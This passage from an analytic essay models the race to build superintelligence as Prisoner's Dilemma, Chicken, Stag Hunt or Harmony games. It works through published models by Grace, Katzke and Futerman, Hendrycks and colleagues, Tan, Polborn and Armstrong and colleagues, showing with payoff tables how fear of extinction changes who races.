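They argue by changing the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T, R, P and S start at 4, 3, 2 and 0. They first lower P to 1, because a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. They then lower T to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Because T now equals R, racing does as well as pausing against a rival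 who pauses, and it still does better against one who races.

Their payoffs also leave out the possibility, which they mention in a footnote and set aside, that human extinction may be substantially worse than letting an adversary dominate. If extinction were bad enough to push P below S while T stayed at 4, the game would be Chicken, and each side would race if its rival paused and pause if its rival raced.

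No one has measured p or q. I think q is probably larger than p, because hurrying rarely makes anything safer, but that doesn't show that q is more than twice as large.

If one side racing alone creates a 5% risk of extinction, the risk when both race would have to be above 10% for the game to become Chicken. For someone who thinks it is 8%, the game would become a Stag Hunt instead.

### Arms races and suicide races

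The Prisoner's Dilemma is still a common starting point for models of the AI race. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is titled *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a single round of the game between the United States and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find that the same two states could be in any of several games, depending on how bad they think losing control would be.

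In 2022, Grace questioned the usual picture by comparing three games. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes the other's possessions, which are worth 10. In her suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. Her third game, the safety-or-suicide race, has a 50% chance of ending like each of the other two.

| Game | Chance of doom if anyone builds | T | R | P | S |
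|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Suicide race | 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

The arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the suicide race, building is a mistake whatever the other side does, so the game is Harmony. Grace compares this to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because they don't want to do it. The safety-or-suicide race is a Stag Hunt. With Grace's payoffs, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma until the chance of doom reaches 45%, and it becomes Harmony at 90%.

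These limits are high because Grace gives extinction the same value as losing everything to the other side. She says she made up the numbers. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10 and everything else stayed the same, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%.

People can race when it isn't in their interest, as Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answering the common claim that AI must be a race because companies and countries are plainly racing. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city needs a better reason to want the biggest horse in its own square than that other cities are doing it. A joint race is also an equilibrium of both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so watching two sides race can't show whether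 either would stop if the other did.

### How likely doom has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the case where the second racer adds no risk. It assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The post assigns that system the same chance of failing whether one side raced or both did.

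The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but for people who fear superintelligence, building it is equivalent to firing a weapon. So a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds superintelligence. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

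In the post's model, racing alone is worse than a joint pause once

p > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold the game is a Stag Hunt, so two sides who trust each other can keep a joint pause without needing to punish cheating.

The formula gives the same risk limit as for a person with no rivals, because someone who breaks a joint pause has no rivals for the moment. The limit therefore depends on what the player hopes to win. The post calls a ratio of nine conservative, which is reasonable for someone who cares about humanity's future or who only wants to be richer. But it is not conservative for someone who hopes to live another 1,400 years, for whom the game stays a Prisoner's Dilemma up to a risk of about 97%.

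The threshold doesn't depend on L, the value of a rival's safe win. The post presents this as an answer to Ash, since fear of losing can never turn its Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But fear of losing affects how much the players have to trust each other. With both risks at 5% and D at 300, as before, racing is worse than pausing by 5.5 if the rival pauses and better by 9.5 if the rival races. The player should pause only if the chance that the rival will pause is above 9.5/(9.5 + 5.5), or 63%. If L is −50 instead of −10, the player needs to be 84% sure that the rival will pause.

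Ash's worry about a secret project is therefore a reason to demand better inspections, even though it doesn't make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a reply under the post, the writer also accepts that the losing side's system might be able to kill everyone. If that risk were high enough, the game would be Harmony instead of a Stag Hunt, and the players would no longer need to trust each other.

### The trust dilemma between states

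Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by accepting the main premises of people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises also make a race extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A country that expected its rival to gain the power to disarm it might attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. The rival could avoid this by keeping the project secret, but the data centres are so large that this is hard. It could also let the other country believe it still had a chance of winning, but that requires a very close race. The second danger is loss of control, since a system able to overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm its owner. The third is that the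 few people who controlled such a system could take over their own country. This third danger makes W smaller for an American who wants to win to protect democracy.

They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a side that defects alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

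The argument gives good reasons why a joint pause would be better than a joint race, but that is also true in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, racing alone must also be worse than a joint pause. The danger of war supports this second condition, because it applies to a country that races alone. The danger of haste mostly makes a joint race worse, and if the joint race becomes bad enough, the game becomes Chicken or Harmony instead of a trust dilemma.

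Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, because the gap between the two equilibria is so wide. This holds in their example, where a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. But however wide the gap, imperfect inspections are enough only if a lone racer would expect to lose a lot by cheating. With both risks at 5%, W at 10, L at −10 and D at 191, a joint pause is better than a joint race by 9.55. Yet each side has to be about 99.5% sure of the other, because racing alone is only 0.05 worse than a joint pause. If D is 1,000, each side needs to be only 19% sure.

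### When losing is as bad as dying

So far, we have assumed that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. Many people who want the United States to race think losing would be far worse than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes their case in "The Free World Must Prevail," part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what even a smaller lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable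 those weapons.

He also thinks defeat could be permanent. Dictators have always had to worry that their soldiers might turn on them. A dictator whose army and police were obedient robots would not have this worry, and could use AI to detect anyone who disagreed. If a Chinese victory would mean this, L is a very large negative number and may be close to −D.

The next table again uses a lone-racer risk of 5%, a joint-race risk of 30% and a W of 10, and varies only how bad it is to lose.

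| L | Keeps a joint pause if D is above | Gives way to a racing rival if D is above | Game between the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 14 | Chicken |
| −10 | 190 | 38 | Chicken |
| −50 | 190 | 134 | Chicken |
| −100 | 190 | 254 | Stag Hunt |

The more a player fears defeat, the worse a catastrophe has to be before the player gives way. Once defeat is more than about seven times as bad as victory is good, the game is no longer Chicken, even though the second racer makes the race six times as dangerous. A player who thinks defeat is exactly as bad as extinction never gives way, whatever the size of D, unless a joint race is certain to end in catastrophe. For that player, pausing against a racer guarantees an outcome as bad as extinction, while racing offers some chance of avoiding it.

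Katzke and Futerman give an example of this reasoning in which the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which will end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. An American government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, even if it fully counts extinction as its own loss, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

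The result changes quickly if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. The same government should then hold back if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 10, building has an expected loss of 1 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.38. Aschenbrenner and his critics therefore disagree largely about how the two disasters compare, and someone can reject his conclusion without thinking that Chinese domination would be harmless.

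Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks that if governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With superintelligence, a country that secretly broke the agreement might win everything.

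This is partly a claim that racing alone would be better than a joint pause, which is false if the player thinks extinction is bad enough. But Aschenbrenner also mentions the fear that others will break out, which can destroy a treaty that both sides would rather keep. With both risks at 5%, D at 300 and defeat counted as equally bad, each government would have to be about 96% sure that the other was complying, compared with 63% when L was −10.

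Aschenbrenner argues for racing, but he writes that the greatest danger comes from a tight race. A country only two months ahead would have no margin for safety, he says, while one two years ahead could slow down for six months at a critical point. So he thinks, in effect, that q is well above p. That belief would give someone who feared extinction much more than defeat a reason to yield to a rival who was certain to race. Aschenbrenner instead wants the United States to get so far ahead that China gives up and accepts a deal.

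Whether racing works for the United States depends on how China responds. If China falls behind and stops, the United States gets something like the payoff for racing alone. If China speeds up, steals the American systems or attacks the data centres, the United States gets the tight race that Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race between governments had begun, and that an American decision to race could start one by convincing China that it had no choice but to race too.

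## How do players behave in Chicken?

In the earlier example of Chicken, the lone-racer risk is 5%, the joint-race risk is 30% and D is 100. Racing alone is then worth 4.5, pausing alone −14.5 and racing together −30. The joint pause is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain 4.5 by racing alone.

### Who gives way?

Chicken has two equilibria in which one side races and the other gives way. In either case, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If both players feared death less, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both would race and the risk would be 30%.

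Each side would rather be the racer. In this example, T is 19 higher than S no matter how large D is, because both include the same expected loss. Greater fear of extinction therefore lowers both payoffs equally, and the two sides still have just as much to compete over.

If the sides are alike, the payoffs don't determine which of them will give way. Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side races with a certain probability. Leaders don't have to toss coins for this to make sense, since a rival may simply be unable to predict what they will do. If x is the chance that the rival races, and a joint pause is worth 0, pausing and racing are equally good when

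x × S = (1 − x) × T + x × P

Solving for x gives

x = T/(T + S − P)

When D is 100, x is 4.5/20, or 0.225. The table shows how the result changes with D.

| D | Chance that each side races | Chance that both race | Chance that neither races | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 49% | 9% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.225 | 5% | 60% | 3.3% |
| 150 | 0.067 | 0.4% | 87% | 0.8% |

Fear greatly reduces the risk in Chicken, but doesn't eliminate it until D reaches 190 and the game becomes Harmony. The mixed equilibrium is safer than having one side give way only when D is above about 85, because then there is a good chance that nobody races. Below that, both sides are too likely to race.

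The mixed equilibrium is fragile. If one side thought its rival had a 30% chance of racing instead of 22.5%, it would do better to pause for certain, and a rival who noticed this would race for certain. Sides that can watch each other are therefore likely to end up in an equilibrium where one races and the other pauses.

It also predicts that the more frightened side is more likely to race, which is probably the reverse of how real people would behave. Each side's probability of racing has to keep its rival indifferent, so it depends on the rival's payoffs. If D is 150 for one side and 50 for the other, the more frightened side races with a probability of 0.70 and the less frightened side with 0.067. The figures in the table are more useful as a rough guide to the danger while two similar rivals are still finding out which of them will yield.

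### Burning bridges

The history of Chicken starts with two peace activists, though the game is often associated with nuclear planners. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport wrote the game as a payoff table in 1965. In W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the winner is the driver who convinces the other that she is more willing to risk a crash.

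The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains how somebody might do this. He starts by observing that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. People stop trucks by walking in front of them, although a collision would harm them much more than the truck. The driver only has to believe that the pedestrian won't step back.

A player can make a threat believable by removing the option to back down. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy advances, which gives the enemy a reason to advance. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy must decide whether to attack troops who can't leave. Schelling gives the example of Xenophon, a Greek commander who placed his soldiers with their backs to a ravine to deter an attack. When Xenophon had to attack a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape.

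The law has a related idea called the "last clear chance". If one driver can no longer stop in time to avoid a collision but the other still can, the law holds the second driver responsible. Schelling finds that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last clear chance to its opponent.

An AI company could commit itself to racing by borrowing so much to build data centres that a pause would bankrupt it. If its rival learned of this in time, the rival would give way, because it would get −14.5 by giving way and −30 by racing. But the rival may have borrowed just as heavily. If each company commits itself before it learns what the other has done, they end up in the joint race, with the 30% risk that both were trying to avoid.

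A racer can make its rival pause without fully convincing it that it will race. When D is 100, the rival should pause once it thinks the chance of facing a racer is above 22.5%. When D is 150, a 7% chance is enough. The more a player fears extinction, the more easily an opponent can make it pause by raising a little doubt about whether the opponent is sensible.

A reputation for recklessness can therefore be useful. Schelling retells part of Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists walks freely past the London police with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. He explains to a young companion that he is safe because the police believe he would use the explosives, not just because he carries them.

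Governments find this harder to imitate. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if the United States sent tanks into Berlin. Schelling accepts that such displays can work, but doubts that a government that has to appear responsible can keep them up forever. A government that actually became reckless would be convincing, but it would also put itself in serious danger. An AI company has a similar difficulty, since an executive who convinced rivals that he didn't mind dying might also drive away his own engineers.

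### Leaving something to chance

A threat of certain suicide is hard to make credible. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) has a chapter titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". O'Neill explains the idea with two people roped together on a slippery slope that ends in a precipice. Neither would jump, but either can step further down, which raises the risk that both will fall. They keep going until one gives in.

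How far down should a player go? Suppose that the rival will give in if the player holds on a little longer, but that holding on carries a risk r of catastrophe. Leaving aside any risk that remains after one side has stopped, the player should hold on if

r < (W − L)/(W + D)

With W at 10 and L at −10, the limit is 33% when D is 50, 18% when D is 100 and 12.5% when D is 150. If both players know the limits, the one with the higher limit can outlast the other. O'Neill reports that Robert Powell, who put Schelling's ideas into mathematical form, defined "resolve" as a similar ratio because it helps determine who prevails.

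The idea may fit AI better than nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, somebody usually still has to decide to launch, whereas the risk in an AI race comes from the ordinary work of building more capable systems, and a catastrophe could happen without anyone choosing it. A racer therefore only has to convince its rival that it will keep working for another month, not that it would choose death.

Nobody knows how much risk each extra month adds. If one side thinks another month adds a 1% risk and the other thinks it adds 20%, the first may hold on longer without being any braver. If the second side is right, the first may hold on too long. Even for nuclear weapons, O'Neill doubted that governments could carry out such schemes, although they had become standard in deterrence theory.

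### Why public statements are poor evidence

In 1971 the political scientist Glenn Snyder published "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics", which compares the two games. Zagare calls the article seminal in *The Deterrence Project* (2018). Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing later tested several theories of bargaining on sixteen case studies of international crises.

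In Chicken, a racer can win by appearing fearless, because this can make its rival pause, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma the rival will race anyway. The next table shows which impression of a racer would lead its rival to pause, depending on the rival's own payoffs.

| The rival's payoffs | The rival pauses | Useful impression to give |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | never | none |
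| Chicken | if it expects the other side to race | fearless |
| Stag Hunt | if it expects the other side to pause | afraid |
| Harmony | always | none |

A leader who says in public that AI is safe may believe it. But a leader who was privately terrified would have a reason to say the same thing to a rival who is playing Chicken, since admitting fear would encourage the rival to race. If the rival is playing a Stag Hunt, a leader who wasn't afraid might instead talk about extinction to persuade the rival to stop, and then race alone.

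To correct a statement for this bias, an observer would need to know which game the leaders thought they were playing. That depends partly on how much they fear extinction, which is what the observer is trying to learn. A warning from someone who is plainly in a game of Chicken is better evidence than a reassurance, because the warning weakens the speaker's position. The warning still isn't conclusive, since the speaker may be trying to impress a regulator or recruit worried engineers.

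Displays of toughness are also hard to interpret. O'Neill points out that the weaker a government is, the more it needs to look strong, so an aggressive act could be a sign of weakness. He describes a model by Barry Nalebuff in which only the actor knows how much he loses by acting tough. In one equilibrium, those who would lose little by acting tough do so, and observers correctly infer that they are strong. In another, nobody acts tough, because observers would think that anyone so eager to prove himself must be weak. The same act can therefore improve or damage a reputation, depending on what the audience already believes.

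A player's conduct can also be misleading. When D is 100, a player will race if it is sure that its rival will stop, and stop if it is sure that its rival will race. Someone who watched only the player that raced might conclude that it didn't count extinction as a loss, even though both players feared extinction equally.

### What an agreement needs

Suppose both sides have paused and want to sign an agreement to stay paused. In a Stag Hunt, inspectors who could show each side that the other had stopped would remove the only reason to race.

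In Chicken, the same inspections could have the opposite effect. When D is 100, a side should race if it is more than 77.5% sure that its rival will pause. If inspectors report that the rival's data centres are switched off, the other side learns that it can race alone.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists changes that make cooperation more likely in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Governments can make mutual restraint more rewarding, reduce the harm of being the only one to hold back, reduce the gain from exploiting the other side, or make mutual defection worse. They can also give each side more confidence that the other will cooperate. In Chicken, that confidence helps only if racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint, so an agreement needs a penalty for breaking it.

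When D is 100, a penalty worth more than 4.5 is enough to make racing alone worse than a joint pause, provided it is certain to be imposed. Each side already prefers to pause if its rival races, so the game becomes Harmony. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where D is 10, a penalty above 9 for racing alone would produce only a Stag Hunt, and each side would also need assurance that the other would pause.

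If inspectors catch a violation only half the time, the penalty when D is 100 has to be above 9 instead of 4.5. Fear of extinction reduces the penalty needed. When D is 150, racing alone is worth only 2, so a penalty above 2 is enough if detection is certain.

Jervis also argues that states cooperate more easily when they can survive being cheated, because they can wait to see what the other side does instead of arming at the first sign of trouble. He illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get slightly ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

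A margin of safety helps in Chicken only if the side that waits can respond effectively to a violation. If it can only join the race, waiting leaves it with the last chance to keep both sides from racing, and it will give way. If it can catch up quickly without much extra danger, or punish the cheater, racing alone becomes less attractive to the other side.

A penalty for breaking a joint pause also has to last as long as the temptation to break it. Jervis observes that leaders can't bind their successors. A president who thinks D is 300 might keep the pause without any penalty, but a successor who thinks D is 100 would have a reason to break the pause on the first day.

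### Threatening to sabotage the racer

There is no world government to punish a country that races. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can deter racing themselves by threatening to disable any project that seeks AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly sabotage the training so the finished system performed badly. If this failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants with malware, then bomb the data centres. Finally, it would threaten assets unrelated to AI.

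Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is much easier than defence. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. A state that raced alone should therefore expect its rivals to disable its project before it is finished.

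Such a threat would lower T, the payoff for racing alone. Suppose that D is 100 and that having its project disabled is as bad for the racer as losing, which counts as −10. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing alone is worth

(1 − s) × 4.5 − s × 10

This falls below zero when s is above 31%, and the game then becomes Harmony. But if sabotage only returned the racer to where it would have been after a joint pause, racing would still be worth trying, however small the chance of success. Sabotage deters racing only if the racer loses something more, such as the money it spent or its chance of catching up later.

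A threat of sabotage can also be more credible than a threat to race. When D is 100, a side that has paused can't credibly threaten to join the race, because joining would lower its payoff from −14.5 to −30. If it could sabotage the racer with little loss to itself, its payoff would rise from −14.5 to nearly 0, so it would want to carry out the threat.

The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Suppose a war would also count as a loss of 100. A government facing a lone racer should then sabotage the project only if it thinks the chance of war is below 14.5%, even if success is certain. The risk might easily be higher than that if one nuclear power bombed another's data centre.

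Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misread an attack and escalate needlessly, and that deterrence depends on rational leaders. They recommend agreeing in advance on what each step means, building data centres far from cities and using cyberattacks instead of bombs where possible. They also want inspections, so that states don't attack data centres that only run ordinary services.

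Some of these precautions conflict. Quiet sabotage is less likely to start a war, and the developer may blame the spoiled training run on bad luck. But a developer who blames bad luck will try again, and other countries will learn nothing from the failure. Open sabotage shows them all that they risk being sabotaged, but it also gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

A racer could also threaten to answer any attack on its data centres with missiles, and so try to push its rival's estimate of the risk of war above 14.5%. The two governments would then be playing Chicken over the sabotage as well as over the AI.

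## Why might someone who fears extinction still race?

Racing can still be the best choice for someone who counts all eight billion deaths as their own loss. Stopping saves lives only if it lowers the risk, and it may not if a rival would take the same risk anyway. Several models start from this idea, but their results differ on how much fear of extinction can restrain a racer.

### Going first or going second

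In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models the end of a race between two states, when either could deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost K to deploy first. With probability p, its system causes a catastrophe for both sides. Otherwise there is a prize worth W, and the follower gets a share f of it. The expected payoffs are:

- Going first: (1 − p) × (1 − f) × W − p × D − K
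- Going second: (1 − p) × f × W − p × D

Both contain the same expected loss, p × D. A player deciding between them subtracts one from the other, and the loss disappears. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If the winner takes everything, so that f is 0, going first is better whenever

W > K/(1 − p)

Deploying is better than a world where nobody deploys only if the prize is larger:

W > (K + p × D)/(1 − p)

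When the prize lies between these limits, each side prefers to go first even though it expects a loss from doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Suppose that W is 15, K is 9 and p is 10%. If D is 100, going first is worth −5.5 and going second is worth −10. If D is 1,000, the values are −95.5 and −100. Going first is better by 4.5 in both cases.

As a benchmark, Tan uses a planner who adds up both sides' payoffs. The planner counts K once but D twice, since both sides die. In the table, K stays at 9 and p at 10%.

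| D | A racer goes first if W is above | Deploying breaks even for the racer if W is above | The planner deploys if W is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 121 | 232 |

A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region because it raises the break-even limit but leaves the racer's limit at 10. Even the planner may be too hasty, since it counts only the two players. If the players are companies, the planner leaves out almost everyone who would die.

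### What the rival would do otherwise

Waiting makes deployment safer in this model. The chance that a system is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk halves every year, from 10% today to 5% in a year. Both sides would then gain by waiting. But Tan's player compares deploying today with letting the rival deploy today, at the same 10% risk, so it never gets the benefit of the extra year.

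D matters again if the rival might wait too. Suppose W is 15 and D is 100. If both sides wait a year and then have an even chance of going first, each expects about −2.4, compared with −5.5 from deploying now and −10 from letting the rival deploy now. A player should therefore wait if it thinks there is more than a 59% chance that its rival will. If D is 1,000, a 9% chance is enough.

The two-by-two game shows the same thing. If the second racer adds no danger (q = p), the gain from racing against a rival who races is

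(1 − p) × (W − L)/2

This contains no D. But if the rival pauses, a large enough D still makes racing worse than pausing. The cancellation therefore explains why someone would join a race that is certain to happen, but not why anyone would start one.

This reasoning also depends on the second racer adding no danger. In the earlier example, joining is worth 9.5 if it adds no risk. If joining instead raises the risk from 5% to 6%, a player should stay out when D, the harm from extinction, is above 950. Someone who cares about all of humanity could easily think extinction is that bad, or 95 times as bad as winning is good.

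Tan explicitly takes the rival's racing as given, calling it "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He says this is why his result differs from that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable. He also accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was years away from AGI would go back to asking whether deployment was worth the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch and respond to each other, and find that endless racing is not an equilibrium once the risk is high.

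A plain-language version of Tan's argument from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that states will race because they consider defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe. This claim is separate from the cancellation, which holds even if defeat is harmless, as long as the prize is worth more than the cost of deploying.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make D look larger. But it could also convince people that a catastrophe is more likely, and p does not cancel. If a disaster raised both sides' estimate of p from 10% to 50%, the racer's limit in the example would rise from 10 to 18, so a prize of 15 would no longer justify deploying.

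### Fining the winner or sharing the prize

One of Tan's remedies is a fine that only the leader pays if its system is unsafe, which makes going first less attractive relative to going second. A fine of 2D would make racers hold back until the prize reached the planner's limit. When D is 100, a fine of 200 would raise the racers' limit from 10 to 32.

Nobody could collect a fine after extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit. He accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

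The deposit could be smaller than his formula suggests. Under the formula, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance in the example. Under the rule he proposes, a developer without a certificate always loses the deposit. If the players care only about expected payoffs, a certain loss of 20 deters them as much as a 10% chance of losing 200. A deposit of 20 is still a fifth of D, which nobody could pay if D were the true loss from extinction.

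The fine also doesn't stop the players from deploying at an expected loss to themselves, although they would wait until the planner approved. When the prize reaches 32, the leader and the follower each have an expected payoff of −10 after the fine.

Sharing the prize works better on paper. The follower's share has to be at least

f = p × D/(K + 2 × p × D)

which is 34% when D is 100 and 48% when D is 1,000. At exactly this share, deployment breaks even for the leader and the planner at the same prize, and the leader has no reason to go earlier. If the follower got half, nobody would gain by being first, because the leader would pay K for the same half.

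Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits of AGI. But he assumes that the winner will dominate its rival in every domain, including war. A loser that weak could not make the winner share. Sharing is easier to imagine between two companies that answer to the same courts than between two hostile states, and the players in his model are states.

### Matching the most reckless rival

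In Polborn's contest, developers choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and its developer more likely to win. But loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the developer with the loosest restrictions reaches that point first.

Any developer that is more cautious than its least cautious rival can relax its precautions to that rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk of extinction. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, even those that care little about winning. The one that values the prize most sets the level of recklessness, because it will accept the most risk for a better chance of winning.

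Suppose that a catastrophe counts as −1, losing the contest as 0 and winning it as 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. There are two developers, and the risk rises steadily as they loosen their restrictions. The result depends on how decisive a lead is:

| Chance of winning with a 10% stronger technology | Risk in the safest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 57% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 42% |

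In the second case, each developer's expected payoff is about −0.39. If both had stayed safe, each would have had an even chance of winning, worth 0.05.

The risk is much higher when one rival is keener to win. If one developer values winning at 0.5 and the other still values it at 0.1, the risk in the first row rises from 6.7% to 23%. The cautious developer accepts this because being stricter would leave the risk at 23% and make it more likely to lose the race.

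Unlike in Tan's comparison, fear reduces the risk here, but only if every developer is afraid. If a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad for both developers as winning is good, the risks in the table fall to 0.7% and 6.9%. There is always an equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions, because no developer can make the world safer by being careful alone. Polborn expects developers to avoid this equilibrium if they can coordinate on something better, or if they move one after another.

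The argument is weaker if every careless project adds to the risk. A developer stricter than its loosest rival would then still lower the risk, and one that feared extinction enough would stay strict.

### When defeat is as bad as disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins by building the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

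In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers defeat just as bad as disaster if e is 1. The model leaves out teams that would prefer disaster to defeat.

At an enmity of 1, a team considers defeat as bad as disaster, so fear of disaster can't make it accept defeat. Armstrong and colleagues assume this level of enmity in the most dangerous races they plot. When enmity is below 1, teams consider disaster worse than defeat and take more care.

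Because disaster always counts as 0, D seems to be missing from the model. In the terms of the earlier examples, however, enmity is

e = (W − L)/(W + D)

The same ratio determines how much risk a player should accept in brinkmanship. The more a team fears extinction, the lower its enmity. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams, with W at 10 and L at −10. Skill ranges from 0 to 1, so a team can gain as much by dropping all safety as by going from the lowest skill to the highest.

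| D | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0% | 17% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0% | 6% |

At a D of 10, the teams in the model think extinction is no worse than losing the race. When they think it is much worse, most of the danger goes away. The model is therefore poor evidence that people who dread extinction will race anyway.

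Some danger can remain even then. If skill varied only between 0 and 0.05, cutting safety would affect who wins far more than skill would. Two teams with a D of 300 that didn't know their own or each other's skill would then run a 61% risk. As in Polborn's contest, even frightened players can be reckless if a small cut in safety is very likely to decide who wins.

The last column is higher because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind would risk losing the lead by being careful. When D is 100, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.55. If it chose a higher level, the second team would have reason to lower its own safety level and overtake it.

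### Are two rivals safer than ten?

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, but Polborn finds the opposite. With ten developers instead of two, the risk in his formula falls from 6.7% to 2.6%, or from 42% to 21% when a lead is more decisive. But the formula only rules out gains from loosening restrictions slightly. One of ten developers could still gain by loosening them enough to overtake all nine rivals. If we rule this out too, the risks with ten developers are about 3.4% and 34%, which are closer to the risks with two but still lower.

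A developer with a small advantage is less likely to win against nine rivals than against one, but its own death is just as bad in both cases. As Polborn writes, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". His result holds as long as no developer values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

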